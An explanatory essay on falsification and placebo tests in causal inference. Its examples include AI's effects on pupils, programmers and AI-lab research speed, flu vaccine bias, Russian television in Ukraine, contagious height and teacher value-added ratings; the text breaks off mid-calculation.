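Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* concludes from the Chinese study that what matters is how pupils use AI. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the average effect. Among pupils with more than five months of use, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than practically any non-user, and the losses were concentrated among these faster users. Users who spent as long as non-users had similar exam scores. But this comparison sorts pupils by how long they spent on homework after they started using AI, so the two groups of users may differ in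 other ways, such as how closely their parents watched them. Strömberg and colleagues say the relationship is not causal, and that making pupils spend longer on homework might not restore their learning.

### Doubling the output of programmers

Companies often measure the effect of AI by comparing their current output with their past output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer.

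*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 802 developers at the company. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed during the year, such as new projects and pressure to meet the target.

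He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer's change in output with the change among coworkers in the same months. They couldn't simply compare users with non-users, because early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers before they adopted AI. Matching would have found few partners for them, since only about 2% of people in a bell-shaped distribution are that far above average. Because the analysis used logarithms, its parallel-trends assumption was that, without AI, both groups' output would have changed by the same percentage. If everyone responded to the target by splitting work into 10% more pull requests, that increase would cancel out.

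Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. It combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further rise of about 31% as the developer accumulates AI-written code. The researchers call the second part an association, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster. More than two thirds of the estimate, measured in logarithms, comes from this second part, for which the evidence is weaker.

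The result also depends on which colleagues are in the comparison group. Developers adopted AI at different times, so a simple analysis partly compares late adopters with early adopters whose output is still growing because of AI. If a late adopter and an early adopter each gain 10 pull requests over the same months, the difference between their gains is zero, although AI helped both. Some newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI.

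| Method used by He and colleagues | Average effect of adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Basic model | +42% |
| Allowing for changes common to everyone in each month | +22% |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted (Callaway–Sant'Anna) | +18%, not significant |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted (Borusyak) | +14%, not significant at the 5% level |

Removing early adopters from the comparison group raises the estimate in the example, but it lowered the estimate at this company. He and colleagues think the last two methods understate the effect because they attribute a company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period and not to AI. They may be right, because 36 of the 113 developers they classed as never adopting had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. If these supposed non-users sped up partly because they were using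 AI, subtracting their speed-up removes some of AI's effect, but subtracting it is correct if the speed-up had other causes. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of increase.

The company also gave its developers an unlimited budget for AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. The result for older repositories is closer to METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down programmers working on established projects.

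More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers could only estimate the effect on the outcome they counted, which for most companies is a step towards what they want.

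### When an AI company speeds up its own research

This problem is harder for a developer such as Anthropic when it asks whether its models are speeding up its own research, because hardly anyone there probably works without them. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained 2× acceleration, which it did not find for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the threshold "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and judged that the model neither crossed it nor was close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

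Whether a speed-up is "AI-attributable" depends on how fast progress would have been without AI. Progress might also speed up because the company bought more computing power, hired more researchers or had a good idea. Suppose progress is now 2.2 times as fast as before, and that computing power and staff alone would have made it between 1.2 and 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply, AI accounts for a factor of between 1.2 (2.2/1.8) and 1.8 (2.2/1.2). We don't know AI's exact contribution, but it is below a threshold of 2 even though the total speed-up is above it.

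One way to look for acceleration is to extend an earlier trend. Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its models' scores on a capability index, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

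The line represents progress without any acceleration, so this is a before-and-after comparison that allows for a steady trend. It doesn't show why a model lies above the line. AI may have contributed even when a model lies on the line, because research may be getting harder, and progress might have slowed without AI. The baseline also includes some AI assistance, because Anthropic fitted the line to a period that ended after its staff had started using Claude Opus 4.5.

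Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A published comparison between teams would be more informative. For example, Anthropic could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others and compare their progress. But teams share code and results, so those that waited would benefit from the others' faster work, and the comparison would understate the acceleration.

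## How does a test for an impossible effect reveal bias?

In the firm with the AI assistant, people who later used it averaged 58 on a test given before it arrived, and everyone else averaged 46. The assistant could not have caused this 12-point gap because nobody had used it yet, so the gap must come from other differences between the groups. Those differences probably also inflate the 20-point gap that appeared later.

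This comparison is a simple falsification test, in which the researcher repeats an analysis where the true effect must be zero to see whether an effect appears anyway. Social scientists usually call this a placebo test, and epidemiologists call it a negative control. Such tests are useful because every method in the previous section relies on an assumption that nobody can check directly. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) found no mention of placebo tests in seven leading political science journals before 2009, but more than 50 articles mentioning them in 2021.

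### A vaccine that seemed to work before the flu season

Many studies had found that older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who were not. Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. They made the same comparison before each flu season, when the vaccine had little or no influenza to prevent. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

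| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the season, but they were already 61% less likely to die before it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that healthier people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season. One possible reason is that people close to death seldom go out to get vaccinated. Many of them would die within months, which would also explain why the gap between the groups shrank over time.

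Adjusting for recorded illnesses made the problem worse by moving the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, also reports that adjustment increased the apparent benefit and that the benefit looked larger before the season. Without the pre-season figures, an analyst could easily have mistaken the larger adjusted benefit for a more accurate one.

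*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports that some researchers questioned whether the pre-season effect is really impossible, suggesting that influenza also circulates in the months around the season. If so, the vaccine should prevent fewer deaths in those months than at the peak, but the apparent benefit was larger before the season than at the peak. The review also describes a study by Wong and colleagues that used nearly random differences in who received the vaccine. In that study, the off-season effects disappeared, as they should if they came from bias.

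The number of deaths that influenza causes also limits how much a vaccine could reduce mortality. *Influenza vaccination and mortality* describes an older Californian population in which 63% of people were vaccinated and mortality was on average 7.8% higher while the virus was circulating. Suppose the vaccine worked perfectly and all the extra deaths were among the unvaccinated 37%. If both groups otherwise had the same risk of death, the unvaccinated group's risk would rise by 7.8 ÷ 0.37 = 21%, and the relative risk would be 1 ÷ 1.21, or about 0.83. Jackson and colleagues studied a different population, but their relative risk of 0.56 is much too low for the vaccine to explain most of the reduction.

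A falsification test can also show whether a correction has worked. The medical news publisher MDedge reports on a later study, led by Michael Jackson, in which vaccination seemed to cut the risk of pneumonia by 40% before the season. Almost none of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for frail and sick people. The earlier comparisons could not separate the vaccine's benefit from the better health of the people who chose it, but none of these results shows that the vaccine is useless.

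### Effect, bias and chance

Eggers and colleagues begin with the parts of an estimate:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

δ̂ = δ + b + ε

Bias is the error that would remain on average if researchers could repeat the study many times, and sampling error is the part due to chance. In the firm, the raw difference had a bias of 12 points. The placebo analysis has the same parts, marked here with a p:

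δ̂<sub>p</sub> = δ<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>p</sub> + ε<sub>p</sub>

The test is informative about bias under three main conditions:

- The true effect in the placebo analysis is zero: δ<sub>p</sub> = 0.
- If the main analysis is sound, the placebo analysis is sound too. If b = 0, then b<sub>p</sub> = 0, and if the margin of error is right in the main analysis, it is also right in the placebo analysis.
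- The placebo analysis can reproduce the suspected fault. If b ≠ 0, then b<sub>p</sub> ≠ 0.

When the main analysis is sound, these conditions leave only chance in the placebo estimate. A test at the usual 5% significance level will then raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. When the main analysis is biased, the placebo estimate centres on some value other than zero, so the test fails more often than that. (This last step also assumes that chance errors are symmetrical and cluster around their average.)

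A researcher has to use knowledge of the subject to defend each condition. If influenza circulates before the season, even a sound study could show a benefit then. Comparing the eye colour of vaccinated and unvaccinated people would satisfy δ<sub>p</sub> = 0, but the study would almost certainly pass even if the vaccinated people were much healthier. Eggers and colleagues therefore advise changing the original analysis only as much as needed to remove the effect.

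### Changing the outcome, the treatment or the population

Before Ukraine's elections in 2014, Russian television signals reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not their neighbours. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used these differences to study how Russian news affected voting. They found that precincts with a better news signal voted more for pro-Russian parties, and estimated that Russian television had substantially increased those parties' support. But the broadcasters might have placed their transmitters near people who already sympathised with Russia.

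Eggers and colleagues use this study to illustrate three ways of building a placebo test.

**A different outcome.** Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced the 2014 vote with existing characteristics of the precincts, such as the percentage of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed. If precincts with better reception still had more Russian speakers after the analysis accounted for distance from Russia and for district, the signal would probably not be as good as random.

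They tested a different treatment by replacing the news signal with the signal for Russian sports programmes, which came from different transmitters. Precincts with better sports reception did not favour pro-Russian parties more. The test works only if sport does not affect votes, but Eggers and colleagues point to evidence from other countries that it can.

They repeated the analysis for Ukrainians who owned satellite televisions and so did not depend on the local signal. Among them, news reception was unrelated to support for Russia. This would be weaker evidence against bias if satellite owners were richer and moved house more often, because where they lived might then be less closely related to what they believed.

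The sports test can wrongly suggest bias if places with good sports reception also tend to have good news reception, which might happen because high ground suits both kinds of transmitter. If the news changed votes, sports reception would then seem to change them too, even in a sound study. Peisakhin and Rozenas avoided this by also controlling for the news signal, which amounts to comparing places with equally good news reception.

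In *Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"*, Eggers and colleagues show that this precaution can help the test detect bias from the placement of news transmitters, even if nobody chose the sites of sports transmitters for political reasons. Suppose two villages receive the news equally well, but only one receives sports well. In that village, convenient terrain may explain both signals. In the other, someone is more likely to have placed a news transmitter nearby to reach a sympathetic audience. The village with poor sports reception would then tend to be more pro-Russian, which the test could detect.

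The supplement also classifies 110 published tests from four political science journals. Of these, 64 changed the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population. The categories can overlap, since an analyst who replaces this year's votes with last year's could also describe the change as moving the treatment into the future.

### Can a friend make someone taller?

In the 2000s, several studies reported that obesity, smoking and drinking spread between friends. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the standard methods of such studies to outcomes they thought very unlikely to spread between friends. They used survey data from 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents who had named a friend also in the survey.

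A friend's acne seemed to multiply a person's odds of having acne by 1.62 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.89), and a friend's headaches seemed to multiply the odds of headaches by 1.47 (0.93 to 2.33). For height the coefficient was 0.18 (0.15 to 0.26), so a friend 10 centimetres taller seemed to add nearly 2 centimetres to a person's own height. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher call all three effects significant, but the intervals for acne and headaches include 1, the value for no effect. The evidence for the height effect is much stronger, because its interval is well above 0.

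The apparent effect on height is also the hardest to explain as real. Adolescents reported their own symptoms, so a friend who often complained of headaches might have made someone more likely to notice and report them, but having a tall friend doesn't make anyone grow. It is therefore safer to assume that the true effect is zero for height than for headaches. However, friends may be similar in height for different reasons than they are similar in weight, and headaches might share more of obesity's biases. Using several outcomes with different weaknesses makes it harder to dismiss all the results for the same reason.

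When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for features of the adolescents' surroundings, all three effects shrank and lost statistical significance, which suggests that shared surroundings had produced much of the apparent contagion. Nicholas Christakis, one of the researchers who had reported network effects on obesity, accepted that people choose friends like themselves and that friends share an environment. But he argued in Yale Daily News' *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009) that his analysis had accounted for both.

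The height result doesn't refute his finding on obesity, because the method may produce a smaller false effect for obesity than for height, or a real effect may exist alongside the bias. Still, anyone who uses the standard method has to explain why a bias that appears for height would not appear for weight. Jens Hainmueller suggested in Harvard IQSS's *Is Height Contagious?* that an experiment that assigned people's social ties would give better evidence, though he doubted that ethics boards would easily approve one.

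### Checking the margin of error

An estimate can be right on average and still come with a confidence interval that is too narrow. In a dispute described by Eggers and colleagues, Achen and Bartels had argued that voters irrationally blamed President Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916. Their evidence was that his support fell more in the beach counties than elsewhere in the state. They calculated that chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

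Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 20 coastal states and every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, keeping only the 593 cases without shark attacks. With a correct margin of error, about 5% should have given a significant result, but 27% did. The original calculation had treated each county's changes as independent, but coastal and inland counties often move apart politically for other reasons. In 32% of the cases, the gap was larger than New Jersey's in 1916, so a gap of that size is not very surprising. This conclusion assumes that coastal and inland voters diverged as often in Wilson's time as in later decades.

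### What a pass or a fail is worth

A failed test can be a false alarm, and a passed test can miss a fault. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to combine a result with what the researcher believed before:

odds that the design is sound, after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if the design is sound ÷ probability of the result if it has the fault)

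Suppose the test raises a false alarm for 5% of sound designs and has 80% power, meaning that it detects the suspected fault 80% of the time. A sound design then passes with a probability of 95% and a faulty one with a probability of 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. The table shows how the test changes the beliefs of a researcher who initially thinks the design is equally likely to be sound or faulty.

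| Power | Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Pass | 4.75 | 83% |
| 80% | Fail | 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 1/16 | 6% |
| 20% | Pass | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 54% |
| 20% | Fail | 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 1/4 | 20% |

With 20% power, a pass hardly changes the odds. It would take about nine independent passes to match one pass with 80% power. If the placebo cannot reproduce the fault, the test fails 5% of the time whether or not the fault is present, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

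The test's power depends on the size of the bias. If the placebo estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2 points, a test at the 5% significance level has 80% power against a bias of 5.6 points but only 20% against a bias of 2.2 points. Passing is therefore good evidence against a large bias but very weak evidence against a small one. Researchers seldom know the power precisely, so Eggers and colleagues treat the formula as a guide to reasoning rather than a way to calculate exact odds.

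The odds of bias before the test also matter. If an experiment assigned people by coin toss, it is still sensible to conclude that the coin was fair, even if a weighted coin might better explain a difference between the groups beforehand, because weighting a coin appears to be impossible. If the odds in favour of a fair coin were 10,000 to 1, a failed test with 80% power would reduce them to 625 to 1. The same failure would be much more worrying in a study where people chose their own treatment, because bias was plausible from the start.

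Two passes and one failure on tests with 80% power multiply the odds by 4.75 × 4.75 ÷ 16, or about 1.4, so the design is slightly more credible than before. This calculation assumes the tests are independent. Tests that use the same people and records often pass or fail together, and then they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

### Testing for bias or subtracting it

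If a placebo analysis measures the bias, a researcher might subtract it from the main estimate. *Role of placebo samples in observational studies* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with a group of people whom the treatment cannot affect. For example, researchers studying how minimum wages and a tax credit for low earners affected deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide used college graduates as this group, because few of them would earn the minimum wage or qualify for the credit.

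Subtraction assumes that the bias is equal in both analyses, whereas a test assumes only that bias in one would produce some bias in the other. Difference-in-differences is a form of subtraction in which the period before the treatment is the placebo and parallel trends is the assumption of equal bias.

Correcting the vaccine estimate for bias can give opposite results, depending on when the bias is measured. Because the estimates are ratios, the correction divides by the bias instead of subtracting it. If the bias during the flu season equalled the bias before it, the corrected relative risk of death would be 0.56 ÷ 0.39 = 1.44, and the vaccine would seem to increase deaths by 44%. If it equalled the bias after the season, the corrected figure would be 0.56 ÷ 0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. Neither correction is trustworthy because the bias was changing from month to month, but the pre-season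 result is still strong evidence that bias exists.

A researcher who has measured a possible confounder could control for it instead of testing with it. Peisakhin and Rozenas, for example, could have added the percentage of Russian speakers to their main analysis. But Eggers and colleagues see a reason to hold some variables back, because a researcher who controls for every available variable has none left to check whether the adjustment was sufficient.

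### Three tests for a study of an AI assistant

The following tests are illustrations with invented numbers. They return to the firm with the AI assistant, where the true uplift was 8 points.

**Outcomes from before anyone had access.** Suppose the firm had also tested everyone a year before the assistant arrived, when future users averaged 54 and the others 42. The analyst can repeat each method one step earlier, treating the later pre-assistant score as the outcome. If the slope used in regression adjustment is again 0.5, the results are:

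| Method | Estimated uplift | Placebo estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing gains | 8 | (58 − 54) − (46 − 42) = 0 |
| Regression adjustment | 14 | 12 − 0.5 × 12 = 6 |

Regression adjustment gives a 6-point effect in a year when nobody had the assistant, so its estimate of 14 is suspect. Comparing gains passes the test because it shows no effect in that year. The main estimates alone would have given an analyst no evidence for preferring 8 to 14. The placebo estimate exactly matches the actual error here because the gap between the groups stayed at 12 points, but gaps are rarely this stable in practice.

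The textbook chapter *Placebo Tests* adds that people must not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the treatment. If employees put off learning to write reports because they expected an assistant, the assistant could affect their scores before it arrived, so the effect would not be impossible.

With monthly records, the analyst can discard everything after the real release and pretend the assistant arrived a year earlier. If the people who later used the assistant gain 4 points more than their colleagues in the six months after the invented date, they were already improving faster, and the parallel-trends assumption looks doubtful. Repeating the test with 20 invented dates also checks the margin of error. About one date should give a significant result by chance at the 5% level, so if six do, the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. This count is only a rough guide because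 neighbouring dates share most of their data.

**Tasks the assistant could not help with.** Suppose the assistant only handles text, and employees also inspect damaged cars in person. If users also improved 5 points more than their colleagues at inspections, something other than the assistant's help with text, such as greater motivation, may explain part of their improvement at reports. But the assistant might affect inspections indirectly, because users who finish their reports sooner may spend the extra time on inspections. The analyst should therefore check how many hours each group spent inspecting cars.

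This test can expose a fault that the tests on earlier data cannot. If a new manager took over the users' team in the month the assistant arrived, the records from before that month would look normal, so a test with an invented release date would not reveal the problem. But a better manager would probably improve the inspections as well as the reports, and this test would detect that.

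## What happened when teacher ratings were tested for impossible effects?

From 2008 onwards, economists in the United States argued over whether pupils' test scores can show how good a teacher is, and much of the argument concerned falsification tests. The disputed ratings come from value-added models, which are regressions that predict each pupil's score from last year's score and other traits, then credit the teacher with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. School officials could use the ratings to decide whom to hire, keep or pay more. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) report in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* that 46 states were introducing new teacher evaluations by the 2015–16 school year, and that 36 of them used value-added ratings or similar measures of pupils' progress.

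### How sorting can distort a rating

The basic equation is

score this year = a × score last year + b × other traits + teacher effect + error

The other traits usually include family income and whether the pupil is still learning English. The method is regression adjustment with a separate term for each teacher. By most estimates, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises a pupil's score by 0.10 to 0.30 standard deviations.

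The equation assumes that pupils with the same recorded history would do equally well with the same teacher. Suppose two fifth-grade classes both averaged 50 points in fourth grade and have equally good teachers, Ms Adams and Mr Brown. The principal puts the pupils who have private tutors in Ms Adams's class, and tutoring adds 4 points to their scores. The equation predicts the same result for both classes, so Ms Adams's rating is 4 points higher than Mr Brown's.

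Many schools sort pupils. Bitler and colleagues found that in about 65% of New York schools, fourth-grade classes differed in their pupils' earlier mathematics scores by more than chance would explain. The equation can adjust for those scores because they are in the data. The greater threat is what a principal knows but the data don't contain, such as which pupils have tutors.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade scores

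A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, Rothstein (2008) used this fact as a falsification test, checking whether pupils' future teachers predict their past progress. If the tutors in the example had started a year earlier, Ms Adams's future pupils would have made unusually large gains in fourth grade, and she would appear to have caused those gains before she taught them.

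Rothstein ran the test on data from North Carolina and found large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Three widely used models failed: one that compared pupils' gains, one that adjusted for the previous score, and one that allowed each pupil their own rate of progress. In the final version of the paper, published in 2010, he concluded that policies using these models would reward and punish the wrong teachers.

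He was particularly concerned about pupils who had just had an unusually good or bad year. In the North Carolina data, the unexplained parts of a pupil's scores in successive years had a correlation of −0.21 in mathematics and −0.19 in reading, so pupils who scored above their prediction one year tended to score below it the next. If a principal gave one teacher many pupils who had just done unexpectedly well, that teacher would get the blame when those pupils' scores fell back.

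The test supports this conclusion only under certain assumptions. It detects sorting into next year's classes, so it reveals bias in this year's ratings only if schools sort pupils in much the same way each year. Whatever schools sort by must also affect later scores in a way the model misses. The statistical calculation must also be valid for the small number of pupils each teacher has.

### Sorting that does no harm

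*Assessing the Rothstein Test* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2012) showed that the second assumption can easily fail. States often publish spring test results too late for principals to use when forming the next year's classes, so a principal may rely on scores from a year earlier.

Suppose two pupils both scored 50 in fourth grade, but one had scored 60 in third grade and the other 40. The principal looks only at the third-grade scores and assigns the first pupil to Ms Adams for fifth grade and the second to Mr Brown. If third-grade learning affects fifth-grade scores only through the fourth-grade score, the two pupils have the same prospects and the comparison between the teachers is fair. But Mr Brown's pupil gained 10 points in fourth grade, while Ms Adams's lost 10. Mr Brown therefore seems to have had a 20-point effect on his pupil the year before they met, so the ratings fail the test even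 though they are unbiased.

Goldhaber and Chaplin confirmed this with simulated data on 16,000 pupils and 800 teachers, whose true effects they had set themselves. The table gives four of their simulations. The test fails when its statistic exceeds 1.11, and the last column shows how closely the ratings would match the true effects without chance error.

| How pupils reached their fifth-grade class | Test statistic | Result | Correlation with true effects |
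|---|---|---|---|
| Each pupil at random | 0.99 | Pass | 0.97 |
| By third- and fourth-grade scores | 8.34 | Fail | 0.99 |
| By fourth-grade class, with teachers then assigned at random | 2.01 | Fail | 0.97 |
| By a hidden trait that affects only fifth-grade scores | 1.00 | Pass | 0.60 |

In the third simulation, the ratings failed even though teachers were assigned to classes at random. Pupils from the same fourth-grade class tended to stay together, so a fifth-grade teacher's pupils shared a past that could look like that teacher's effect. The ratings did not fail when each pupil was assigned separately at random. In the last simulation, the ratings were badly biased but still passed. This would happen in the first example if the tutors started only in fifth grade, because the earlier scores would show no sign of the tutoring.

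The size of an impossible effect also does not reliably indicate the size of the bias. In the second simulation, the false effects on earlier scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, about three times that of the teachers' true effects, even though the ratings were sound. Smaller false effects also appeared when principals sorted students only by fourth-grade scores, which the model adjusts for. These appeared because the test fits a straight line to a slightly curved relationship between past scores.

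These simulations are less reassuring the more luck affects test scores. If luck matters, the pupil who scored 60 and then 50 is probably abler than the one who scored 40 and then 50, so Ms Adams has the better pupil and her rating will be too high. Goldhaber and Chaplin leave this kind of error out of their equations because analysts have other ways to correct for it. They also cite results from Rothstein suggesting that leaving out older scores may cause little bias. Rothstein accepted in correspondence that his test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias, but a failure is still a reason to investigate how a school forms its classes.

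### Small samples and lessons that fade

In *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, Kinsler (2012) objected mainly to the test of the third model, which allows for each pupil's rate of progress. The test relies on statistical theory that assumes very large samples, but each teacher has only a few pupils, and fewer still have the several years of scores from one school that the test needs. Kinsler's simulations showed that the test performs badly with so little data, and he proposed a replacement that is less sensitive to sample size.

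When he applied the new test to Rothstein's North Carolina data, models that assume a teacher's effect lasts forever still failed. A model that let the effect fade at a more realistic rate passed, but it failed Rothstein's original test, so passing required both the new test and the new assumption about fading.

Suppose an excellent fourth-grade teacher adds 10 points to her pupils' scores and half of that gain fades within a year. A model that assumes all 10 points last will show an unexplained loss of 5 points in fifth grade. If the school keeps these pupils together, their sixth-grade teacher will seem to have caused that loss, even though it happened the year before. The failed test would correctly indicate a problem with the model, which wrongly attributes the loss to the fifth-grade teacher. But the problem would come from the assumption that gains last, and could arise even if no hidden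 trait affected how pupils were sorted into classes.

### Moving the teachers

Experiments test for bias more directly. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger (2008) randomly assigned two classes to each pair of teachers, one class per teacher, with both teachers in the same grade at the same Los Angeles school. If the ratings are right, the class of a teacher rated 5 points above a colleague should finish 5 points ahead on average. The predictions were generally unbiased, and a larger experiment, the Measures of Effective Teaching project, found the same. Both experiments compared teachers within schools, so they are weaker evidence for comparing teachers at different schools.

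In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff defend their 2014 study, which tested teacher ratings using teachers' ordinary job changes. When a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next fourth-grade class should do worse than the last one by the amount the ratings predict. They calculated each rating without data from the two years being compared, so that one lucky class could not raise both the rating and the score it was meant to predict. In New York, when the average rating changed by 1 point, scores changed by about 0.96 points. The 4% shortfall was within the margin of error.

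Rothstein got similar results from North Carolina data but raised several objections, which Chetty and colleagues described and responded to. One was that the study had left out teachers without ratings, who made up 16% of the New York observations. Rothstein preferred to keep them and give them an average rating of zero.

Chetty and colleagues replied that counting unrated teachers as zero creates its own error, because teachers tend to work with colleagues of similar quality. Suppose a teacher rated −10 leaves and an unrated one arrives. If the correlation between colleagues' quality is 0.2, as it was in New York, the newcomer's expected quality is −2. Scores should rise by 8 points, but a rating of zero predicts a rise of 10, so accurate ratings would seem to overstate differences between teachers. In the 30% of New York's school, grade and subject groups where every teacher had a rating,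 the estimate was 0.99.

Rothstein's other main objection rested on a new falsification test. Changes in the teachers' average rating also predicted changes in their pupils' scores from the year before, with a coefficient of 0.17 in New York. This seemed to show better teachers were arriving at the same time as better pupils.

According to Chetty and colleagues, the link is mechanical, because the ratings and the earlier scores partly come from the same data. Suppose a school's mathematics curriculum happened to match the test in 1993, which added 6 points to every score that year. The pupils who reached fifth grade in 1994 took that test in fourth grade, so their earlier scores are 6 points higher than those of the equally able pupils who reached it in 1995. The fifth-grade teacher's rating averages three years, including 1993, so it is 2 points too high. She leaves after 1994, and an equally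 good teacher with an accurate rating replaces her. Between 1994 and 1995, the teacher's rating therefore falls by 2 points and the pupils' earlier scores fall by 6.

When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the coefficient on earlier scores fell from 0.17 to a statistically insignificant 0.05. Excluding everyone who had moved between grades within a school reduced it to 0.03. Neither exclusion much changed how well the ratings predicted current scores. If abler pupils had been going to better teachers, some of the link between ratings and earlier scores would probably have remained, so the mechanical explanation is convincing for most of that link.

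The remaining disagreement about the average is fairly small. Rothstein's estimate for North Carolina was 0.93 after he controlled for earlier scores, and 0.86 after he also included the unrated teachers. So even by his figures, at least 86% of a difference in ratings reflects a real difference in teaching.

But ratings can be right on average and still be unfair to individuals. Suppose two teachers both have a rating of +10, but the first has a true effect of +15 and the second +5, because the second always gets the easier class. Their average rating is correct, but each rating is wrong by 5 points, and more years of data would not correct the error. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure this kind of error. A district can rely on the average to judge whether its pupils would benefit from keeping highly rated teachers, but the average doesn't show whether the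 rating of a teacher facing dismissal is accurate.

### Can a teacher make pupils taller?

Bitler and colleagues tested a different impossible effect, that of teachers on their pupils' height. New York's schools measure height every year as part of a fitness assessment, so the researchers could put it into the equation in place of test scores. They used records of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils from 2007 to 2010. The table shows how widely fourth-grade teachers' "effects" varied, in standard deviations of each outcome.

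| Model | Height | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common model | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Common model, adjusting for differences between schools | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Model that separates yearly classroom variation | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Under the common model, a teacher one standard deviation above average appears to add about two thirds of an inch to each pupil's height. Teachers have no plausible way to cause such an effect, which is about a quarter of the 2.5 inches that children of this age grow in a year.

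Schools seldom seem to group pupils by height, so sorting probably doesn't explain the apparent effects on height. Pupils' earlier heights differed between classes by more than chance in about 10% of schools, compared with 65% for mathematics. In most versions of the model, the correlation between teachers' ratings for height and for mathematics was close to zero. In one version it was 0.20 in fourth grade, which the researchers could not explain.

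The researchers then tested whether chance differences between individual pupils were enough to produce the result. They shuffled pupils at random among the teachers 499 times and recalculated the ratings. The false effects on height now had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Some variation remained because small groups of children always differ a little, but it was far below the 0.22 in the real data, which means something was affecting whole classes at once.

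Teachers' apparent effects on height did not persist from year to year. The correlation between a teacher's height ratings in successive years was between −0.17 and 0.01, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for mathematics. A class might seem to have grown unusually fast because someone measured everyone with their shoes on, for example, and that mistake would not recur with the teacher's next class. But careless measurement is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Bitler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a national survey of younger children, whose heights were measured by trained assessors.

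### Teacher or classroom?

Ratings from small classes are noisy, so analysts usually multiply each one by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards the average of zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For one year's class, the factor is

reliability = teacher variance ÷ (teacher variance + classroom variance + pupil variance ÷ number of pupils)

Teacher variance measures how much teachers' lasting effects differ. Classroom variance covers whatever affects a whole class for one year, such as a disruptive pupil or a noisy building site on test day. Pupil variance covers the remaining differences between individuals, which matter less in a larger class because they partly cancel out.

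Suppose the teacher variance is 0.02, the classroom variance 0.02 and the pupil variance 0.5, and that the class has 25 pupils. The last term is then 0.5 ÷ 25 = 0.02, and separating the classroom variation gives

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.33

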